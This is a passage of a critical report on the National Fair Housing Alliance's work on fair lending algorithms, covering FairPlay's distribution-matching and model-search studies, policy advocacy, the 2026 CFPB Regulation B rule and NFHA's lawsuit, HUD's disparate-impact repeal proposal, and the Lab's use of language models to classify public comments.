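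The fairer model also weighed its inputs differently. In the national nonlinear underwriting model, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value accounted for 78% of the baseline's decisions and 65% after matching. NFHA needs this kind of change because much of the racial gap comes through these two inputs. But some of the lost weight moved to the number of homes in the building and to whether the loan came through a wholesale lender, which rose from about 1% to 6%. These inputs might help predict default, or they might partly stand in for race. Merrill and colleagues don't report a test that would distinguish between these possibilities, although auditors using the PPM framework are supposed to look for such proxies.

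FairPlay had a commercial interest in the result. It had raised $10 million to help banks and lenders correct their decision systems, according to FairPlay's *The State of U.S. Mortgage Fairness*. FairPlay staff built the models and made up four of the seven authors, while NFHA staff prepared the data, managed the project and reviewed the code with the PPM framework. The Wells Fargo Foundation, linked to a large mortgage lender, helped fund the work. The findings may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the study before lenders rely on them.

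Merrill and colleagues called their findings preliminary and recommended repeating the study with declined applications included. The Lab's list of publications doesn't include such a follow-up. Akinwumi sounded more confident in a National Fair Housing Alliance (2024) press release, saying the study indicated that lenders could reduce disparity "without undercutting accuracy and profitability". The team measured accuracy but not profit, which also depends on loan size, interest and the cost of each default.

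### Searching across types of model

The FairPlay method changes how developers train a model. The Lab's next major technical study, *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi et al., 2025), examined whether a lender could get a fairer result just by choosing a different model. It started from model multiplicity, the fact that many models can be equally accurate and still treat people differently.

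Two lending models can each judge 80 of 100 applicants correctly but be wrong about different people. If one mostly errs by rejecting Black applicants who would have repaid, while the other spreads its errors evenly, the second is fairer and equally accurate. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy will not notice the difference.

Most research on finding such models takes one type of model and adjusts its settings, which Samad and colleagues call a vertical search. They proposed a horizontal search, which compares different types of model before fine-tuning one. It needs less computing power and expertise, so a small lender could use it on its own or as a first step.

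They tested five types of model on HMDA data from 2021: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), naive Bayes (which treats each input as separate evidence) and k-nearest neighbours (which copies the most common outcome among the five most similar past applicants). The method came from a 2021 paper by Michelle Lee and Luciano Floridi, who had applied it to data from 2011. A lender decides what it values, measures each model against those aims, and compares the trade-offs on a chart, rather than looking for one correct definition of fairness.

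Samad and colleagues first calculated six standard fairness measures. The table gives three of them as percentage-point gaps between white and Black applicants. Equal opportunity compares creditworthy applicants' chances of approval, the false positive measure compares how often the model produces false positives, and predictive parity compares how often its positive predictions are right.

| Model | Equal opportunity gap | False positive gap | Predictive parity gap |
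|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 24 | 43 | 3 |

The random forest had the largest gap on five of the six measures and the smallest on predictive parity, so its ranking depends on which measure a lender chooses. The paper's "equal odds" column also seems to contain an error, since it lists the random forest's gap as 24 points but the paper's formula gives 33.5.

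Samad and colleagues then simulated a single lender with $1 billion to lend. Each model ranked the applicants, and the lender approved the safest first until the money ran out. They plotted the share of Black applicants denied against the expected value of the loans, which they used to represent financial inclusion. The random forest without race as an input produced the highest loan value but denied more Black applicants. Naive Bayes with race as an input denied the fewest.

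These results show a trade-off more clearly than they show a less discriminatory alternative. The random forest was the most accurate model, with a median just above 67%, and naive Bayes was the least accurate, so a lender could not simply swap one for the other. A lender also could hardly adopt the version that denied the fewest Black applicants, because using race to decide applications risks violating fair lending law's ban on intentional discrimination.

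A more serious problem is that public HMDA data do not show who repaid, so Samad and colleagues assumed that every approved loan was repaid and that every denied applicant would have defaulted. Accuracy in this study means agreement with lenders' past decisions. If a lender wrongly rejected a Black applicant in 2021, a model that approves the same person is scored as making an error. NFHA's case rests on the belief that many past decisions were unfair, which makes agreement with them an awkward standard for judging a fairer model. Samad and colleagues describe their findings as a foundation for further work, and the study is best read as a demonstration of the procedure.

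They also overstate the result of the earlier FairPlay study, writing that distribution matching "decreased borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%". Distribution matching narrowed the difference in prices between groups, which is much smaller than the cost of a loan. Cutting borrowing costs by 20% would lower a 4% mortgage rate to 3.2%, saving 80 basis points rather than the 1.6 in the earlier example.

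### Objections to the search

A common objection to searching for fairer models is that the search has no natural end. The next model might always be fairer, so a critic could always say the lender stopped too early. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) responds with statistical tools for estimating what a search is worth and a procedure companies can use to show that they searched enough. Samad and colleagues prefer a looser standard based on a lender's resources. They want lenders to record which models they considered and why they chose one, and regulators to give guidance on how thorough a search should be.

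A lender may also find a model that looks fairer only in the data it has. Laufer and Raghavan (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that comparing models without fresh data is fundamentally difficult, so the definition of a less discriminatory algorithm can't be purely mathematical and must include a standard of reasonableness. They also identify limits on how efficiently companies can search for such algorithms, but find evidence that these limits are weak. This supports asking lenders to search reasonably, but not to prove that they found the fairest model possible.

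Others worry about arbitrariness. If two equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, whether that person gets a mortgage depends on which model the lender happened to pick. Samad and colleagues cite the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who think this becomes serious mainly when many companies use the same model and the same people lose out everywhere. A search gives the lender a reason for its choice but doesn't remove the arbitrariness.

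A lender that used only the horizontal method could reject a type of model that a little tuning would have made fairer. Samad and colleagues took the settings for some of their models from the 2021 paper, so the random forest's large gaps might come from those settings rather than from the type of model. They also left out neural networks, which FairPlay had used.

Finally, companies may not search unless someone makes them. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of fair lending programmes, asked companies why they tested for discrimination "given the lack of a legal requirement". Samad and colleagues relied partly on a 2024 report in which the CFPB told lenders to include searches in their testing, but federal rule changes have since weakened the pressure on lenders to do so.

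### Property descriptions and FairLensKit

At a 2025 conference in Pittsburgh, the Lab presented a poster on its research into property descriptions written by language models. The research covered seven models, some open and some proprietary, and aimed to find discriminatory advertising language and separate the social and contextual factors that might cause it. NFHA calls the results preliminary, and its summary gives no figures, so it isn't yet possible to say which models were biased or by how much.

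The Lab offers FairLensKit, a tool for students, data scientists and people who work on policy. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Applications* page, users can apply different fairness techniques to a predictive model and see charts of its fairness and accuracy before and after.

FairLensKit sounds like the debiasing toolkit that NFHA promised in 2022. By then, NFHA had finished the design, planned to complete the toolkit in 2023, and predicted that it would increase the number of fairness techniques by 5–10% a year, from about 30. NFHA later said in a press release that it would evaluate FairPlay's algorithms for inclusion (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2023). But NFHA gives no launch date for FairLensKit, doesn't connect it to the earlier plan, and doesn't mention distribution matching when describing it. FairLensKit may be the promised toolkit under a new name, or a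 later and more modest replacement. NFHA presents it as a way to learn about and compare techniques, and there is no sign that a lender has used it to correct a working model.

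## How it has tried to shape policy

NFHA began asking regulators to act on biased lending models before the initiative released any technical tools. In March 2021 five federal agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, requested public comments on how financial institutions use AI. NFHA and 43 other organisations replied with ten requests, summarised in NFHA's *Leading Civil Rights, Consumer, and Technology Advocates Urge the Federal Financial Regulators* (2021).

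The request they considered most important was that regulators define "model risk" to include discrimination. Regulators already expected banks to guard against models that could lose them money. By that standard, a model that predicts defaults well is good, however many creditworthy Black applicants it turns away. Under the broader definition, the staff who check a bank's models would also have to look for discrimination.

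In December 2021, NFHA and authors from FairPlay published a more specific policy agenda for the same regulators. NFHA summarises it on the Lab's research page.

| Subject | July comment | December agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Review lenders' use of AI in depth, including whether it complies with fair lending law | Set clear expectations for fair lending testing |
| Less discriminatory alternatives | Not among the ten headline requests | Clarify how lenders should search for them |
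| Model risk | Include discriminatory outcomes in the definition | Broaden the guidance, and add guidance on models bought from other companies |
| Data | Share regulators' data and models, and make lenders disclose more about their AI | Improve data transparency and research |

FairPlay's Kareem Saleh had told Congress that May that lenders feared a search for fairer models could later count against them. Clear instructions from a regulator would have eased that fear. They would also have brought customers to FairPlay and SolasAI, which both sell fairness software and had both signed the July comment.

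### The years of access

The Biden administration was sympathetic to these arguments. In October 2022 the White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which had no legal force. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. They match the Lab's five pillars almost one for one. NFHA may have helped to shape the White House's thinking, or it may just as easily have borrowed the structure afterwards.

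Rice submitted a written statement to a Senate forum on high-impact AI in October 2023 and testified to both chambers of Congress in 2024. In February 2024 NFHA joined the government's new AI safety consortium, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NFHA (2024) promised to help develop guidelines for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) and risk management strategies based on its own PPM auditing framework. There is no sign that the consortium adopted the framework.

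The Lab also entered a NIST contest that year to distinguish AI-written text from human writing. NFHA reports that some of the Lab's models did this very accurately but were less accurate at identifying which chatbot had written a text. Another 2024 project compared the experience of federal agencies' chief AI officers with what the job requires.

Through this work, NFHA got policymakers to hear its views, but it's much harder to show that NFHA changed a rule. The closest match between its requests and a regulator's later actions is the 2024 report in which the CFPB told lenders to search for less discriminatory models as part of their testing. Many other groups had also asked for stronger oversight, so NFHA can't claim all the credit.

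### What the CFPB changed

On 22 April 2026, under the Trump administration, the CFPB issued a final rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, removed much of the legal pressure behind those searches.

The most important change for the initiative concerns disparate impact. Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to lenders. NFHA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes the revised regulation as stating that the Act does not provide for one. A neutral-looking criterion that acts as a proxy for a protected trait now breaks the rules only if the lender designed or applied it to favour or harm people because of that trait.

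Under the old regulation, a lender that ignored an equally accurate but less discriminatory model could be breaking the law even if it did not intend to discriminate. Now someone challenging the lender under Regulation B has to show intent. That is especially difficult with machine learning, because software can find a proxy for race without anyone intending it.

The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. NFHA fears that lenders could now market loans mainly to white neighbourhoods and leave other communities to high-cost lenders. The third change affects special purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for groups that have trouble getting credit. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, says the rule significantly limits for-profit lenders' programmes, particularly those based on race, colour, national origin or sex. NFHA's *National Fair Housing Alliance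 Sues CFPB and Acting Director Vought* (2026) reports that such programmes helped nearly 58,000 people between 2022 and 2024, counting only loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

The CFPB concluded from the Act's wording that the "best reading" does not authorise disparate-impact claims and that it did not need to consider the Act's purpose.

The rule matters less for mortgages than for other loans. As LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains, the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over loans secured by a home. The rule will probably most affect credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans, which the initiative has studied much less.

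### NFHA's lawsuit

NFHA sued the CFPB and its acting director, Russell Vought, on 27 May 2026 in the federal district court in Washington. Its co-plaintiffs are Rise Economy, a Californian non-profit, and two companies that help lenders test for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI. They want the court to strike down the rule.

NFHA's best evidence on disparate impact is historical. In 1971 the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that a neutral employment practice could be unlawful because of its effects. NFHA points out that a Senate report on the 1976 version of the credit law cited *Griggs*, and that the Federal Reserve wrote the effects test into Regulation B the following year. In 1994 the Justice Department and seven other federal bodies agreed that the law covered disparate impact. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination,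 though this is weaker evidence, since bills fail for many reasons.

The argument from the law's wording is easier to challenge. NFHA says the credit law's phrase "on the basis of" is the same language the Court used in *Griggs*. But in *Griggs* the phrase appears in the Court's explanation of the employment law. The employment law itself also forbids certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. That wording refers to effects much more directly, and the credit law has no equivalent. When the Court recognised disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), it relied partly on that Act's "results-oriented language", as NFHA (2026) notes in a comment to the housing department.

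Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court and says the Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. If it does, NFHA's lawsuit could end with a national ruling against disparate impact in credit, which a later administration could not reverse with a new regulation.

The plaintiffs make procedural claims that don't depend on how the courts read the Act. They say the CFPB skipped a required small-business review, relied on assumptions to estimate costs and benefits, and allowed only 32 days for comments, including Thanksgiving. They also dispute Vought's authority to run the agency. Mark Paoletta has since become acting director, but their objection concerns who was in charge when the CFPB issued the rule. In August they added a claim that the CFPB had failed to consult the appropriate banking regulators, according to *Consumer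 Groups Bring New Challenge in ECOA Lawsuit* (Clark, 2026). If they win only on procedure, the CFPB could follow the correct steps and reissue much the same rule.

The plaintiffs must also show that the rule harms them. BLDS and SolasAI say they have already lost work because lenders need less of their help. They have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, the loss suggests that some lenders were paying for fairness testing mainly because of the law. That would be a problem for the initiative, which needs lenders to adopt its methods.

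The case is before Judge Beryl Howell. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so lenders have operated under the new rule since July. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, and a decision is unlikely before then. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a separate challenge in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The two courts could reach different conclusions.

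### The housing department's proposal

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has meanwhile proposed weakening the protection that mortgage borrowers still have under the Fair Housing Act. On 14 January 2026, it published a plan to repeal its disparate impact regulations, according to the ACLU's *HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026).

Those regulations, which date from 2013, require the claimant to show the disproportionate effect and the company to show its legitimate interest. The claimant can still win by then proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In 2020 the first Trump administration made claims harder to bring, and in 2023 the Biden administration restored the original test. *At-Risk Communities & the Proposed HUD Rule*, by three members of the Lab (Mugge-Durum, Lam and Akinwumi, 2026), traces this history and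 connects the latest proposal to an executive order against disparate impact that President Trump signed in April 2025.

HUD can't overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, so people could still bring disparate-impact claims in court. But judges would have to work out the details of the test without HUD's regulations, and borrowers could expect little help from HUD. NFHA quotes HUD Secretary Scott Turner as saying the rule was "headed for the ash heap of history".

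Davis Vanguard's *HUD Faces Backlash over Plan to Repeal Key Anti-Discrimination Regulation* (2026) reports that NFHA and 173 other groups asked HUD to abandon the proposal, arguing that the 2015 decision had settled the matter. The National Association of Realtors (NAR), a trade group for estate agents and a sponsor of the Lab's 2026 symposium, also told HUD that disparate impact was settled law and that the department should keep using it, according to NAR's *The Washington Report* (2026). It isn't clear whether HUD has since issued a final rule.

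### Counting the comments

The Lab responded to both rule changes by using language models to analyse the public comments sent to the agencies. *The People of America Said No* (Lam, Mugge-Durum and Akinwumi, 2026), the larger analysis, began with 64,502 comments on the CFPB's proposal. About a third, 21,755, came from the same template. From the rest, the team kept the 702 letters of at least 250 words, which it called substantive.

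The team used four models (Claude, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek) to identify which of the three changes each letter discussed and to label the writer as supporting or opposing each one. It checked a sample by hand and averaged the models' results. It found that 96% opposed the change on disparate impact, 96% opposed the change on discouragement and 93% opposed the change on special purpose credit programmes. Opponents included industry groups such as the Mid-Size Bank Coalition of America.

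These percentages describe about 1% of all the comments. NFHA nevertheless said in its press release that 96% "of the unique comments submitted" opposed the end of disparate impact, which suggests a sample of more than 42,000 comments when it was 702. The length requirement also favours organisations and people with time to write a page. Lam and colleagues don't say how many letters they checked by hand or how often the models disagreed. The models also had no label for mixed views.

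The general finding is still believable. NFHA (2026) says the CFPB itself acknowledged that most comments were against the proposal.

In the HUD study, Mugge-Durum and colleagues analysed 592 of the 1,109 comments, because HUD had not yet published the others. They used DeepSeek-v3, Gemma-3, GPT-OSS and Llama-4 Maverick to estimate how likely each comment was to belong to each of five classes. Three classes covered substantive opposition, moderate support and substantive support. The other two were for comments that made no such argument but showed whether the writer supported the Trump administration.

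The confidence required to put a comment in a class was 50% for Gemma, 61% for DeepSeek, and 66% for GPT-OSS and Llama. If all four models gave a 60% probability that a letter opposed the rule, only Gemma's result would count as opposed. The team set these cut-offs using the models' own average probabilities, and it reports no comparison with comments that people had classified. It found opposition was by far the largest class for every model, but its written findings give no overall percentage.

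The team also asked which groups the commenters thought the repeal would harm. It listed low-income renters and veterans among the "protected classes", but the Fair Housing Act doesn't protect people on the basis of income or military service. Low-income renters and veterans might benefit from a disparate-impact claim if a policy also harmed a protected group, such as disabled people, or if a state law covered income or military service.

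A bigger problem is that the Lab drew a conclusion the counts don't support. Lam and colleagues wrote that the level of opposition "establishes that the agency made clear errors in its factual findings", but a public comment period is not a vote. The meaning of a law passed in 1974 doesn't depend on how many people want it to cover disparate impact, so 96% opposition doesn't show that the CFPB has misread the Act, and a rule based on a misreading would be unlawful even if everyone had supported it.

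An agency is legally required to consider important objections raised in comments and explain its response. One letter containing good evidence that the CFPB ignored could therefore help NFHA more than a thousand letters that simply object. The Lab could have used its models to list the distinct arguments in the letters and check whether the CFPB answered each one. This would have been harder than measuring support, but directly relevant to NFHA's claim that the agency failed to respond properly.

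### Where the work is aimed now

States have become more important to NFHA as federal agencies have retreated. The Lab and the University of Michigan had already surveyed 480 state AI bills from the 2024 legislative sessions. According to NFHA, most of the bills aimed to strengthen existing consumer protections, and legislators were increasingly interested in regulating software that adjusts rents.

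Some states are also defending disparate impact directly. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing and lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

That month the Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). It argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. The same objection could threaten the initiative's technical work. FairPlay's distribution matching uses race in training a model, and a court might consider that a race-conscious choice. NFHA would reply that a lender can't find or fix racial disparities without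 looking at race.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. NFHA wants any federal AI policy to include civil rights standards, as the Lab argued in an April 2026 post. NFHA now judges AI bills against a set of principles it calls AI PLACES and continues to send comments to federal bodies, including NIST. In August it told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, who had asked for advice, that financial AI should be explainable. NFHA (2026) called explainability standards "essential safeguards" rather than constraints. As the minority party, the Democrats could not pass a bill on their own.

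NFHA has also opposed surveillance pricing, in which companies use what they know about individuals to set the prices they charge them. The Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy on personalised pricing, and on 25 September 2026 NFHA and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights led 27 organisations in asking it to ban surveillance pricing outright (Smith, 2026, *National Fair Housing Alliance and The Leadership Conference Lead Coalition*).

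This demand continues Rice's 2021 warning about software that charges more to borrowers who compare fewer lenders. But it goes further than the initiative's demand that mortgage lenders correct their risk-based pricing, not abolish it. A mortgage rate based on someone's credit history is also a personalised price, so any ban would have to separate charging people for the risk they pose from charging them whatever they are likely to accept, even though a single pricing model can do both.

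The NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report*, whose authors include Akinwumi and Samad, describes 2025 as a year of "institutional adoption and deregulation" for AI in housing. It covers AI at federal housing agencies, among estate agents and in property insurance. Its policy recommendations include protecting civil rights in automated housing systems and fully funding local fair housing enforcement.

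Funding for local fair housing groups may matter as much as the rules on AI. Attempts to cut it forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services, according to NFHA. These groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 discrimination complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024, but NFHA warns against reading the fall as a decline in discrimination. People turned down by a model are also less likely to complain, because they rarely know how it treated anyone else.
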